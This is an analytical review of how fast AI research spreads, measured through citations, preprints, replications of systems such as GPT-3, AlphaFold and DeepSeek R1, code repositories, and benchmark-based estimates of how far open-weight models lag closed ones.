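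Preprints are a better candidate for a real acceleration. Sutton and Gong (2017) checked which papers from 63 selective computer science conferences were also on the preprint server arXiv. The share rose from 1% to 23% in the ten years to 2017, and passed 60% in machine learning. Of the 2017 conference papers on arXiv, 56% had appeared there in some version before or during peer review. Sutton and Gong note that follow-on work sometimes appeared before the original had been presented at a conference, and that the two were occasionally presented in the same session.

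*Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) covers 4,392 conference papers that were all eventually posted as preprints. Papers posted before acceptance had 65% more citations in the following calendar year than those posted afterwards. This figure is adjusted for the conference, the authors' prominence and how long the preprint had been available.

By coincidence, 65% is almost exactly the speed-up needed to explain Li and colleagues' result. But Feldman and colleagues caution that they have not shown that early posting causes the extra citations, since their model leaves out differences in the quality of papers and in where the authors work. Part of the advantage could also disappear once everybody posts early, because when two teams have the same idea and only one posts it early, that team may receive citations that would otherwise have gone to the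 other.

Preprints can also make uptake look faster than it is. Suppose every paper takes 900 days from the moment it becomes public to reach 25 citations. If authors start posting preprints 180 days before the conference and the analyst counts from the conference, the measured time drops to 720 days. Readers see the work 180 days earlier, but they don't build on it any faster once they have seen it. Li and colleagues list a vision network, the CSWin Transformer, that seems to have reached the citation threshold in a single day, which is hardly possible unless researchers had read the paper beforehand.

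### How long researchers go on using a language model

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tried to measure use instead of mentions. The study follows 62 language models released between 2019 and 2023 through 108,514 papers that cite them. GPT-4.1-mini read each sentence containing a citation, along with the sentences around it, and classified whether the citing paper only mentioned the cited model, used it unchanged, or trained it further. The last two count as adoption if the model helped to produce a scientific result, but not if it only helped with writing.

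By this standard, 22,504 of the citing papers, about a fifth, had adopted a model. When Trišović checked the classifier against sentences labelled by hand, it had a false-positive rate of 6% and found only 58% of the real cases of use. The study compares each model's yearly use with its own peak, so the missed cases don't change the shape of the curve if the classifier misses the same share every year.

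*Time-to-peak* is the age at which a model's yearly use is highest. *Lifespan* is how long yearly use stays at or above half of that peak. Trišović estimated both by fitting a parabola to each model's yearly counts. Use typically rose, peaked and then declined. Each later release year was associated with a 27% shorter time-to-peak and a 23% shorter lifespan. The table gives the peak age for each group of models. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures.

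| Release year | Years of data | Peak age in years | Middle of the observed ages | Date of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 4.0 | 3.5 | Start of 2023 |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 | 3.0 | Spring 2023 |
| 2021 | 5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | Late 2023 |
| 2022 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Start of 2024 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Mid-2024 |

Trišović drops models whose fitted curve was still rising at the end of 2025, since nobody can yet tell when they will peak. This excludes only three models, so it makes little difference. The shorter record for newer models is a bigger problem. A model from 2023 has three yearly counts, at ages of roughly 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 years, and is included only if its fitted peak comes before 2.5 years.

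Fitting a parabola to three points can also produce a peak that has not happened. If 20, 90 and 100 papers use a model in three successive years, its use is still growing, but because growth has slowed, the fitted curve peaks when the model is 2.2 years old.

When the data contain little information about the peak, a fitted parabola tends to peak near the middle of the years observed. The reported peaks are close to those midpoints in every group. If each peak had fallen exactly at the midpoint, the same calculation would have shown time-to-peak shrinking by about 19% a year, even if the way researchers use models had not changed.

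Trišović tested for censoring by leaving out the youngest models. The yearly shortening in time-to-peak dropped from 27% to 24% for models at least three years old and to 18% for those at least four years old. Trišović argues that if censoring had caused the shortening, it would have fallen toward zero. But this test still compares 2019 models that have seven years of data with 2021 models that have five. If each model's peak simply fell at the midpoint of its data, time-to-peak would shorten by about 15% a year in that group, which would account for most of the 18%.

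The other checks do not settle the matter, because none of them gives every model the same number of years. The pattern held when Trišović controlled for model size, kept only one model from each family, used monthly counts and fitted more flexible curves. It also held when the cut-off for lifespan moved from half the peak to anywhere between 30% and 70%, but that check could hardly have failed. A parabola that has height P and falls by k times the squared distance from its peak stays above a fraction θ of the peak for 2√((1 − θ)P/k) years, so changing θ multiplies every lifespan by the same factor and leaves the yearly percentage change the same.

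Even so, some of the shortening is probably real. If the 2023 models had followed the same parabola as those from 2019, their use would still have been climbing steeply in 2025. But Trišović classed only one of the 21 as still rising and 19 as past their peak. A fairer comparison would look at the first three years of every model and count how often use fell between the second and the third.

Even if the time from a model's release to its peak has really shortened, a single event might explain it. All five groups peaked between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024, as one would expect if the wave of new models after ChatGPT had displaced the old ones all at once. Models from 2019 would then have had four years before the wave arrived and models from 2022 hardly any, even if researchers had always switched at the same speed. Distinguishing this from faster switching will require data on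 models released after 2023.

The study also covers adoption by people who don't develop models, such as a sociologist who uses one to sort newspaper articles. Trišović estimates that only about 0.4% of citing papers trained the model further. She also points out that routine use without a citation makes older models' lifespans look too short, so lifespans could have declined more steeply than measured.

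Comparing whole waves of technology avoids having to find a peak for each model. *This Time Is Different* (2026) counts scientific papers that mention terms from different branches of AI in their titles or abstracts. The number of papers on generative AI grew by 33% to 69% a year, depending on the starting year, compared with 12.5% to 18% for deep learning and 19% to 21% for natural language processing. The comparison is uneven because the starting years lie between 2010 and 2018 for generative AI but between 1995 and 2005 for the other two, long before deep learning took off. The term "neural networks" also accounts for 95% of the deep learning papers, so the count includes a lot of much older research.

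Peak growth rates are easier to compare. They were about 90% a year for generative AI, 50% for deep learning and 40% for natural language processing. This suggests generative AI spread faster. But the rates measure uptake across all fields of research, from physics to the humanities, and are weak evidence of how soon rival developers could build the same systems.

### The disruption index and its five-year wait

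Citation counts measure how much attention a paper gets, but not whether it replaced earlier work. The *disruption index* is meant to measure replacement. It is calculated from the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references (A), cite both (B), or cite only its references (C). The index is (A − B)/(A + B + C). It ranges from −1, when all of these later papers are in group B, to +1, when all are in group A.

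If 60 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite both and 120 cite only the predecessors, the index is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2. The usual version counts five years of citations, so it could not be calculated for the Transformer, published in the second quarter of 2017, until the second quarter of 2022.

In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) calculated the index in three ways for research on language processing. All three versions stayed close to zero even while Transformers were replacing recurrent networks. The 2014 paper that added attention to a recurrent network scored +0.10, and BERT scored −0.06. The Transformer paper had no usable score because its citation records were split up.

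They then looked for an earlier sign in the text of papers. From about 39,000 language-processing preprints posted between 2013 and 2022, they selected 23,567 on modelling sequences such as sentences. A language model read only the title and abstract of each and recorded whether the authors took recurrence for granted, argued against it or reported its limitations. It had to support each judgment by quoting the abstract. The team calculated each category's share of papers every quarter and flagged any share that stayed more than two standard deviations above its early average for two quarters in a row.

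The alarm went off in the first quarter of 2016, 25 quarters before the disruption index could have given a result for the Transformer paper. Twenty of those quarters are the index's five-year waiting period. Only the other five, which came before the Transformer paper, could have given anyone advance warning.

The team repeated the exercise for computer vision, where deep networks replaced hand-designed image features after AlexNet appeared in late 2012. The first alarm came in the first quarter of 2013, 19 quarters before the index could produce a result but one quarter after AlexNet, so it gave no advance warning.

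### Would it have worked as a live alarm?

The 2016 alarm went off because the share of papers that took recurrence for granted had risen from about 20% to 62%. The shares that criticised recurrence or reported its limitations never reached the threshold. An observer at the time would have correctly concluded that recurrent networks were booming. Despite its timing, the alarm gave no indication that Transformers would displace them.

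A surge in a method's use does not always end with its replacement. In the same data, the share of papers using Transformers rose from zero to 47% by 2022. A monitor designed to detect papers that treated the Transformer as standard would almost certainly have triggered an alert during that rise, but Transformers still underlie nearly all language models in 2026.

The exact timing of the 2016 alarm is also uncertain. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tried 108 combinations of settings, and 74% produced an alarm, always between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016. Those two quarters immediately follow two of the early periods used to calculate the average, so the alarm may have gone off about as soon as the rules allowed. If so, the five-quarter lead depends partly on where the early period ended.

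Anyone monitoring the literature live would also have to know which assumptions to watch. When the team had a model group the papers' assumptions without mentioning recurrence, reliance on recurrence emerged as one of 16 clusters, but only the eleventh largest. In vision, the first alarm came from papers that argued against the old approach, a signal that gave no alarm in language. Somebody following several signals for each of many assumptions would get frequent alarms. The two past cases cannot show how many would be false, because the team chose both already knowing that a shift had taken place.

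Running the language models for both cases cost less than $11, so the method could be used on hundreds of assumptions. The models' majority verdict was right for 74% of 97 abstracts labelled by people, and for 88% of those clearly about sequence modelling. This accuracy seems good enough to be useful, though a model trained after 2017 may recognise hints of the coming change that a reader in 2016 would have missed.

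A convincing test would be to publish a list of assumptions and alarm rules now and check them in several years. Even then, the monitor would cover only published research, so a laboratory that replaced the Transformer in private would not trigger it.

### Citations and capability

Faster citation growth does not show that AI systems became more capable. A paper that tries a new method and finds no benefit adds as much to the count as one that uses it to set a record. One of the most-cited machine learning papers in Li and colleagues' data describes PyTorch, a software library. The paper's 7,370 citations show how widely researchers use the library, but not whether their experiments succeeded.

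Being first also attracts citations. *Constructing BERT Models* (2026) compares successive generations of language models descended from BERT. Later generations received fewer citations than earlier ones, even after allowing for when each paper appeared, and the gap was wider after three years than after one. The study attributes this to the earlier models' pioneering position. An improved successor can therefore attract fewer citations than the original even when it performs better.

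To show that a capability has spread, someone has to rebuild the system and measure what it can do. Code repositories can reveal such attempts sooner than citations, but neither a citation nor a copied repository shows that anyone has reproduced the result.

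## Replications and code releases: how long others took to rebuild a result

A system and another team's replication of it usually have fairly clear dates, but only a handful of cases are well documented. A "replication" can also be anything from a full retraining that matches the original's accuracy to a small model that shows the same behaviour on school mathematics. The lag between the two dates therefore means little unless one also knows what the second team had to work from and how close its result came to the original.

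### GPT-3 and the routes to a copy

Ben Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities cover GPT-3 and eight similar language models. Cottier distinguishes four ways a developer can acquire a model or method. In open publication, the owner releases it. In replication, another team trains a model with the same architecture from random starting values and gets within 2% of the original's benchmark scores. In incremental research, a developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and produces something comparable or better. In multiple discovery, two teams have the same idea independently.

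DeepMind's Gopher, finished seven months after the GPT-3 paper, came from incremental research. DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers for such a model, and Cottier thinks it mainly lacked the insight that scaling up would improve results so predictably. Google had the same resources but took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with its PaLM model. Cottier thinks Google took longer because it had focused less on scaling.

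A team at Meta was the first to set out to copy GPT-3 and arguably succeed. Its OPT-175B appeared in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. On the 14 benchmarks with results for both models, OPT scored about 2% lower on average, just within Cottier's limit for a successful replication. Cottier has since written that OPT probably should not count as one, and a note added to the study in 2023 says OPT is very likely significantly weaker overall. If so, 23 months is only a lower bound on the time to a faithful open copy.

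Cottier counted nine other models in GPT-3's class that were released before OPT. All came from incremental research, and none had widely available weights. Rich companies could therefore reach GPT-3's level within a year or two by building their own model, while most researchers had to wait for someone to publish one. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 but fell well short.

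Little of the 23 months went into building OPT. Cottier estimates that Meta needed 78 days from the start of the project to a trained model, compared with 92 days for GPT-3. Meta published the paper four months after training ended, so about 16 months must have passed before the project began. Waiting made the project much cheaper. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $1.7 million for OPT and $12 million for GPT-3, and attributes most of the difference to better chips.

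OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months, and Cottier estimates that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. Cottier believes both delays probably slowed other developers significantly, but does not estimate by how much. The time from publication to replication does not capture this slowdown, because a rival who works from the paper starts later but takes just as long.

It is also hard to tell how much the original result helped those who rebuilt it. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models forward by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. DeepMind had already begun scaling up its language models when GPT-3 appeared, so a company starting from nothing would probably have needed more than seven months.

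Cheaper models spread faster in the same period. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a copy of GPT-2 in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced the original. GPT-3 needed about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-2. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, came out in August 2022, between four and five months after OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Cottier roughly estimates that training Stable Diffusion cost one thirty-sixth as much as training GPT-3.

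### Two generations of AlphaFold

In December 2020, DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 in a 30-minute talk at CASP14, a biennial contest in predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. DeepMind gave no indication of when other scientists would get access. David Baker's group at the University of Washington took ideas from the talk and released its own model, RoseTTAFold, about six months later, in June 2021. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, but for a month it was the best such model that other scientists could use. On 15 July 2021, seven months after the talk, journals published both teams' papers and DeepMind released its code.

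DeepMind's code let others run AlphaFold 2 but not train it, because the company left out the training procedure and some of the data. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) supplied both, trained a model from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Their journal article appeared in May 2024, 34 months after DeepMind's release, but this overstates the lag by more than a year because OpenFold was already in training during the 2022 CASP contest.

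OpenFold's rebuild of AlphaFold 2 relied partly on the original model. The team trained OpenFold on about 132,000 experimental structures and on structures it predicted with AlphaFold 2 for about 270,000 more proteins. Without DeepMind's weights, the team would first have had to train a weaker model to make those predictions.

The OpenFold experiments also give an idea of how much more compute an exact copy needs than a good one. Full training took about 50,000 hours of graphics-processor time, but the model reached 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 hours, or 3% of the total. Ahdritz and colleagues caution that models with so little training do not learn rarer structural features, so a single accuracy score can make a rough copy look better than it is.

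DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, in May 2024. It published a detailed description of the method but initially no code, and barred commercial use. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, four months later. Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed in November. Ouyang writes in *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* that the model matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy and that companies could use it freely.

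Doctoral students led the work on Boltz-1 and built it in four months, so they must have started about two months after AlphaFold 3 came out. Ouyang reports that scale was the biggest challenge. Most academic teams in the field use only a handful of graphics processors, and the students had to borrow more from the US Department of Energy and a biotechnology company.

The lags were similar for AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, but the copies of AlphaFold 3 came closer to the original. The groups rebuilding AlphaFold 3 had a full paper, AlphaFold 2's code and OpenFold to work from, while Baker's group had started on AlphaFold 2 from a half-hour talk.

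### From o1 to R1, and from R1 to its copies

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in a long written chain of steps before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a reward. It did not publish the algorithm, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

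On 20 November, DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview online and reported scores at o1-preview's level on two sets of mathematics problems. A post from the same day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, described it as stronger than o1-preview in mathematics, similar in coding and weaker elsewhere. DeepSeek released the finished R1 and its weights on 20 January 2025. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, describe its performance as comparable to o1's.

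The first model with mathematics scores similar to o1-preview's came out ten weeks after it. R1 came out less than seven weeks after the full version of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The usual figure of four months is the time from o1-preview to R1, which were not equally capable.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as DeepSeek's R1. Moonshot reported a score of 77.5% on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, against 79.8% for R1. Two companies reaching similar results at the same time suggests that the short lag did not depend on one exceptional team. However, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models, which would make R1 a less independent result.

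#### Why the method was easy to try

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains the training method, and much of it is simple. DeepSeek began with its existing language model, V3, and gave it problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. Correct answers earned a reward, with a further reward for using the required format. The algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), then compared each answer with the others in its group:

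A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the reward for one answer and A is its *advantage*. If only correctness counts and 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Unlike PPO, an older algorithm, GRPO doesn't need a second neural network to estimate how good an answer is.

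A model called R1-Zero, trained this way with no worked examples to imitate, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME problems. (A later version of the paper gives 77.9%.) DeepSeek added further training stages to turn R1-Zero into R1, mainly to make its writing more readable and broaden its abilities.

#### Five days and a hundred days

On 25 January 2025, five days after R1's release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported a small reproduction of R1-Zero. According to Mercer and colleagues, the team trained an open-weight mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, about one hundredth of R1's size, by reinforcement learning on 8,000 problems, using PPO instead of GRPO. The model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, and its score on an easier set of problems from 52.4% to 77.2%. Its reasoning grew longer and it began to check its own work, as R1-Zero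 had.

The small model reproduced the effect but was still far behind R1 in capability. Five days is so short that the team had probably been running similar experiments before R1 appeared. Even so, the result showed that the method worked on another company's model, with a different algorithm and little data.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the reproductions of R1 that had appeared by May 2025. DeepSeek had released R1's weights but not its training data or many of its settings. Most teams in one large group tried to match the smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, rather than R1 itself, and trained their own models on reasoning that R1 had written.

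The best copies matched DeepSeek's distilled model at 32 billion parameters but fell well short at about 7 billion. At the larger size, DeepSeek's model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME problems. Two copies, Light-R1 and AM, scored 73.0% and 72.7%, and the others ranged from 56.7% to 68.0%. At the smaller size, DeepSeek's model scored 55.5% and the best copy 36.7%. Small differences mean little here, because the contest has 30 problems and each is worth more than three percentage points. Several teams may also have trained on test questions by accident. Only two of the copies compared here have reports that mention removing such questions from the training data.

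Other teams replicated R1's reinforcement learning on smaller models. The largest that Zhang and colleagues list had 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1. A hundred days after R1's release, published replications had reproduced its method at this smaller scale and matched some of its distilled models, but none had rebuilt the full model.

R1 may have influenced more work than just the projects that copied it. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one researcher says that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

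### An optimiser and a gold medal

Muon is an example of how long a training method can take to go from public code to use in a very large model. It is an optimiser, which decides how to change a model's parameters after each batch of training data. AdamW, the usual choice since about 2018, sets a step size for each parameter separately, while Muon computes one update for a whole matrix of parameters. The averaged gradient, which gives the direction of improvement, can be written as U × S × Vᵀ, where S holds the strengths of its different directions. Muon drops S and steps along approximately U × Vᵀ, so weak directions get about as large a step as strong ones.

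Keller Jordan and collaborators published Muon's code in October 2024 and used it to set speed records for training a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. In February 2025, Moonshot AI reported training a 16-billion-parameter model with Muon, after changing how Muon scales its steps and adding a term that keeps parameters small. In July 2025, the company released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, which it had trained using Muon and a new method to stop values in the attention layers from growing too large.

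The lag from Muon's code to Kimi K2 was nine months, compared with 63 months from AdamW to LLaMA, though much of AdamW's lag reflected Meta's late start. Researchers have also proposed many optimisers that nobody used at this scale. It helped Muon that anyone could test it with little compute and that its benefit held in larger models.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had earned gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but they kept their methods private. About four months later, on 27 November, DeepSeek released the open-weight model DeepSeekMath-V2. Willison (2025) noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* that anyone could now download a model with the same level of performance.

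DeepSeekMath-V2 matched the score under easier conditions. The closed models were tested on new problems, but solutions to those problems had been public for months when DeepSeek released its model. DeepSeekMath-V2 is also specialized for mathematics and needed a lot of computation per problem to reach gold level. OpenAI had described its system as a general-purpose reasoning model, so DeepSeek matched it in olympiad mathematics but not necessarily in other areas.

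### Are the lags getting shorter?

| From | To | Lag | What was public | How close the copy came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 announced, February 2019 | Brown University copy, August 2019 | 6 months | Paper, smaller versions | Similar |
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Gopher trained, December 2020 | 7 months | Paper | Better |
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | Paper, paid access | Slightly lower scores, probably weaker in use |
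| AlphaFold 2 talk, December 2020 | RoseTTAFold, June 2021 | 6 months | A 30-minute talk | Less accurate |
| AlphaFold 2 code, July 2021 | OpenFold article, May 2024 | 34 months, but trained much earlier | Paper, weights, code to run it | Equal |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4 to 5 months | Paper | Similar use, different design |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months | Paper | About equal |
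| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Boltz-1, November 2024 | 6 months | Paper | About equal |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, November 2024 | 10 weeks | Scores, outline of the method | Equal in mathematics |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Scores, outline of the method | Similar to the full o1 |
| R1, January 2025 | Hong Kong model, January 2025 | 5 days | Paper, weights | Same effect, much weaker model |
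| Muon code, October 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 months | Code | Modified method at far larger scale |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | 4 months | Scores | Equal on the same problems |

The table's times for GPT-3 (23 months) and R1 (five days) are not directly comparable. OPT was an attempt to rebuild a whole model at full size, starting from a paper, while the Hong Kong team reproduced one stage of training on a model that another company had already built and released.

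Counting only the fastest known follower of each closed system gives a fairer comparison. On that measure, the lag fell modestly over six years, from six or seven months for GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 to between ten weeks and five months for DALL-E 2, AlphaFold 3, o1 and the olympiad systems.

Differences in cost could explain part of the variation in these times. Gopher's developers had to train a huge model from scratch, whereas reinforcement learning for reasoning starts with a finished language model. DeepSeek already had V3, and a company without such a model would have taken longer to match o1. Stable Diffusion was cheap to train, which helps explain why it followed DALL-E 2 within five months, while open copies of GPT-3 took about two years.

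Differences in openness should have made the later results slower to replicate. OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and training settings but revealed much less about o1, and the olympiad systems' developers revealed even less. Followers still caught up somewhat faster, which is the best argument in the table that diffusion has really sped up.

Rebuilding a result may not have become faster once work starts. Meta took 78 days to produce OPT, and the Boltz-1 team took four months. But Meta had waited about 16 months before starting, while the Boltz-1 team had waited only about two. If those projects are typical, the main change is that developers now recognise an important result and start copying it sooner. That fits Cottier's view that attention, more than know-how, separated the leading laboratories in 2020. However, two projects in different fields are weak evidence, and the price of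 chips can also delay a start.

The dates are too uncertain to measure how much the lags have fallen. The choice between Gopher's two dates changes the lag for GPT-3 by a year, and the lag for o1 is either ten weeks or four months depending on which DeepSeek model counts. The table also includes only successes, so it omits EleutherAI's failure to match GPT-3 and any recent result that others are still trying to rebuild. Leaving out these unfinished attempts (right-censoring) means the newest cases will tend to be fast ones. The latest lag in the table ends in November 2025, and one more slow case could change the apparent trend.

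In the cases since 2019, at least one other team with enough compute has often matched an important closed result within about seven months. An open copy of equal quality has sometimes taken much longer.

### What code repositories can date

Thirteen hand-picked lags cannot represent the thousands of machine learning papers that appear every year. Code repositories might provide a larger sample. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, records when a repository was created, when each change was made, and how many people have "starred" (bookmarked) it. Machine learning is unusually well covered. *GitHub Repositories with Links to Academic Papers* (2020) found that three quarters of a sample of repositories that cite papers were about machine learning.

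Calculating lags also requires matching each repository to a paper, which the website Papers with Code did for years. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes how the site tracked the main machine learning conferences and preprint categories and looked for GitHub repositories that mentioned the papers. Its coverage was good for core topics but poor for applications such as medicine, where many papers are behind paywalls. Volunteers supplied much of its benchmark data according to their own interests.

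These records can date the release of the authors' own code fairly well, but they are less reliable for independent implementations. A repository may have been created months before its owner made it public, and one that names a paper may be unfinished or broken. Companies rarely post their private rebuilds, so Gopher would not have shown up as a follow-up to GPT-3.

Published studies mostly measure how many papers come with code. Zhou, Brunke and Tao (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, found that the share at least doubled between 2016 and 2021 at major machine learning, robotics and control conferences. *Paper2Code* (2025) reports a share of only 19.5% for three leading machine learning conferences in 2024, but it counted only papers with a GitHub link in the abstract. Many authors put the link elsewhere, so the true share is probably much higher. The two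 studies therefore don't show that sharing has declined.

Released code saves time, though perhaps less than expected. Cottier estimates that the lack of an open implementation of GPT-3's training delayed EleutherAI's largest model by two months and Meta's OPT by two weeks. EleutherAI also saved about a month by using GPT-3's published settings instead of searching for its own. These estimates have wide ranges, but they suggest that code matters more to small teams, and that releasing it would have shortened OPT's 23-month lag only slightly.

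Nobody seems to have measured the time from a paper's release to another team's first working implementation across a large sample of papers, although that would be the most useful figure. Researchers could take every paper from one conference, search for independent implementations, test whether they reproduce the main result, and report the share of papers reproduced within six months. Including the papers that nobody rebuilds would avoid the selection problem in the table above.

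Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, examined the code for 31 benchmarks that test the safety of language models. They spent over 220 hours on 27 repositories, or about eight hours each, mainly to find out whether the original code ran. The code ran for 68% of the 31 benchmarks, but for only 39% without changes. Checking an independent implementation's results would take longer, unless AI agents can do most of the work.

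#### Stars and citations

GitHub stars are much easier to collect than test results and might be an early sign that people are using a piece of work. Zhou and colleagues found that popular repositories generally belong to highly cited papers. Chu and colleagues found a weaker connection when they compared safety benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same topics, such as "jailbreaks" that get a model to ignore its safety training. The benchmarks gained stars faster than the other papers but did not gain citations significantly faster.

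A randomly chosen benchmark has more stars per day than a randomly chosen other paper about 65% of the time (95% confidence interval 55% to 75%) and more citations per day about 56% of the time (45% to 66%), counting ties as half. The intervals overlap a great deal, and the star comparison leaves out papers without a public repository while the citation comparison includes them, so the real difference between the two measures could be small.

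Among the benchmarks alone, the rank correlation between stars per day and citations per day was 0.47, where 1 would mean that both put the benchmarks in the same order. Stars are therefore a partial guide to academic use, but too weak to replace citations. Benchmarks with a highly cited author tended to have more stars, and those with working code had more citations than those without accessible code. Chu and colleagues stress that none of these correlations shows causation.

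Future studies will also lack a continuous record. Papers with Code shut down in July 2025, although Coursera reports that its data remain available. Codesota, a company that hopes to replace it, reports in *Papers with Code* (2026) that the old address now leads to a list of trending papers and the leaderboards are gone. In June 2026, an engineer at Hugging Face announced a new version. According to nielz_r's *Reviving Papers with Code*, AI agents extract results from papers and the engineer checks them by hand. The new version so far covers only selected high-impact papers, and by default it ranks them by how quickly their repositories gain stars.

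## Benchmark records: how many months the followers are behind

Benchmark scores cover far more systems than the handful of well-documented replications do. Some benchmarks have scores for hundreds of models, so an analyst can estimate how far behind a follower is by finding when a frontier model first reached the same score. This method does not distinguish between followers that copied a paper, distilled a rival's model or had the idea independently.

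### From a score to a number of months

A follower's lag is the time between its release and that of the earliest frontier model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures this lag with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, but the lag depends only on when the frontier first reached 51.

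The method needs a scale that works for models released several years apart, and no single benchmark provides one. Models from 2023 fail nearly every question on the hardest tests of 2026, and the tests of 2023 can't separate the newest models because they all score close to 100%. SemiAnalysis calls every benchmark "a product of a particular era" and considers it a mistake to measure all models with one fixed set of benchmarks.

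Item response theory, a statistical method from school and psychological testing, offers a way around this. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses its simplest version. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model therefore has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as other models' results link them. If model B beats model A on an easy test, and model C beats B on a hard test that A never took, the fit will normally place C above A.

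Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is the most widely used scale of this kind. It combines many benchmarks and estimates both the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The scores rank models and show how far apart they are, but a lead of 8 points does not mean that a model is 8% better.

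### A worked example

Epoch AI published a table of ECI scores with its May 2026 estimate of the open-weight lag. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5. The best earlier closed model, GPT-5 Pro, scores 150.2. The lag is therefore 153 days, or five months.

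Small errors in the score change the estimated lag a lot. The uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, the first closed model to match it is GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and the lag is 8.4 months. At the high end, the only model that scores higher is GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6, so there is no lag.

That range overstates the uncertainty, because the models share much of the error. The intervals for Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 all extend about three points down and eight points up, which suggests that much of the uncertainty is about the top of the scale rather than any one model. If Kimi K2.6's true score is 159, Gemini 3 Pro's is probably above 153.5 too. Gemini 3 Pro is still the first closed model to match Kimi if Kimi and the closed frontier models are all placed at the low end of their intervals, or all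 at the high end.

Epoch AI allows for shared errors by resampling. It draws many random sets of scores from the original data, refits the index to each set, and compares the two models within the same set. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the sets. Epoch AI applied this rule to every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate would raise the average to six months.

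A lag of six months fits the other evidence better than four. Over the same period, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure better describes how long ago open-weight and closed models might plausibly have been level.

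The lag also depends on the day it is measured. On 19 April 2026, no open-weight model in the table had reached GPT-5's score from the previous August, so open models were 8.4 months behind. The next day, Kimi K2.6 cut the lag to five months. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops. Epoch AI's average for 2026 includes the days between releases, but most analysts measure the lag when a new open-weight model comes out, which is when it is lowest.

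### How long frontier models went unmatched

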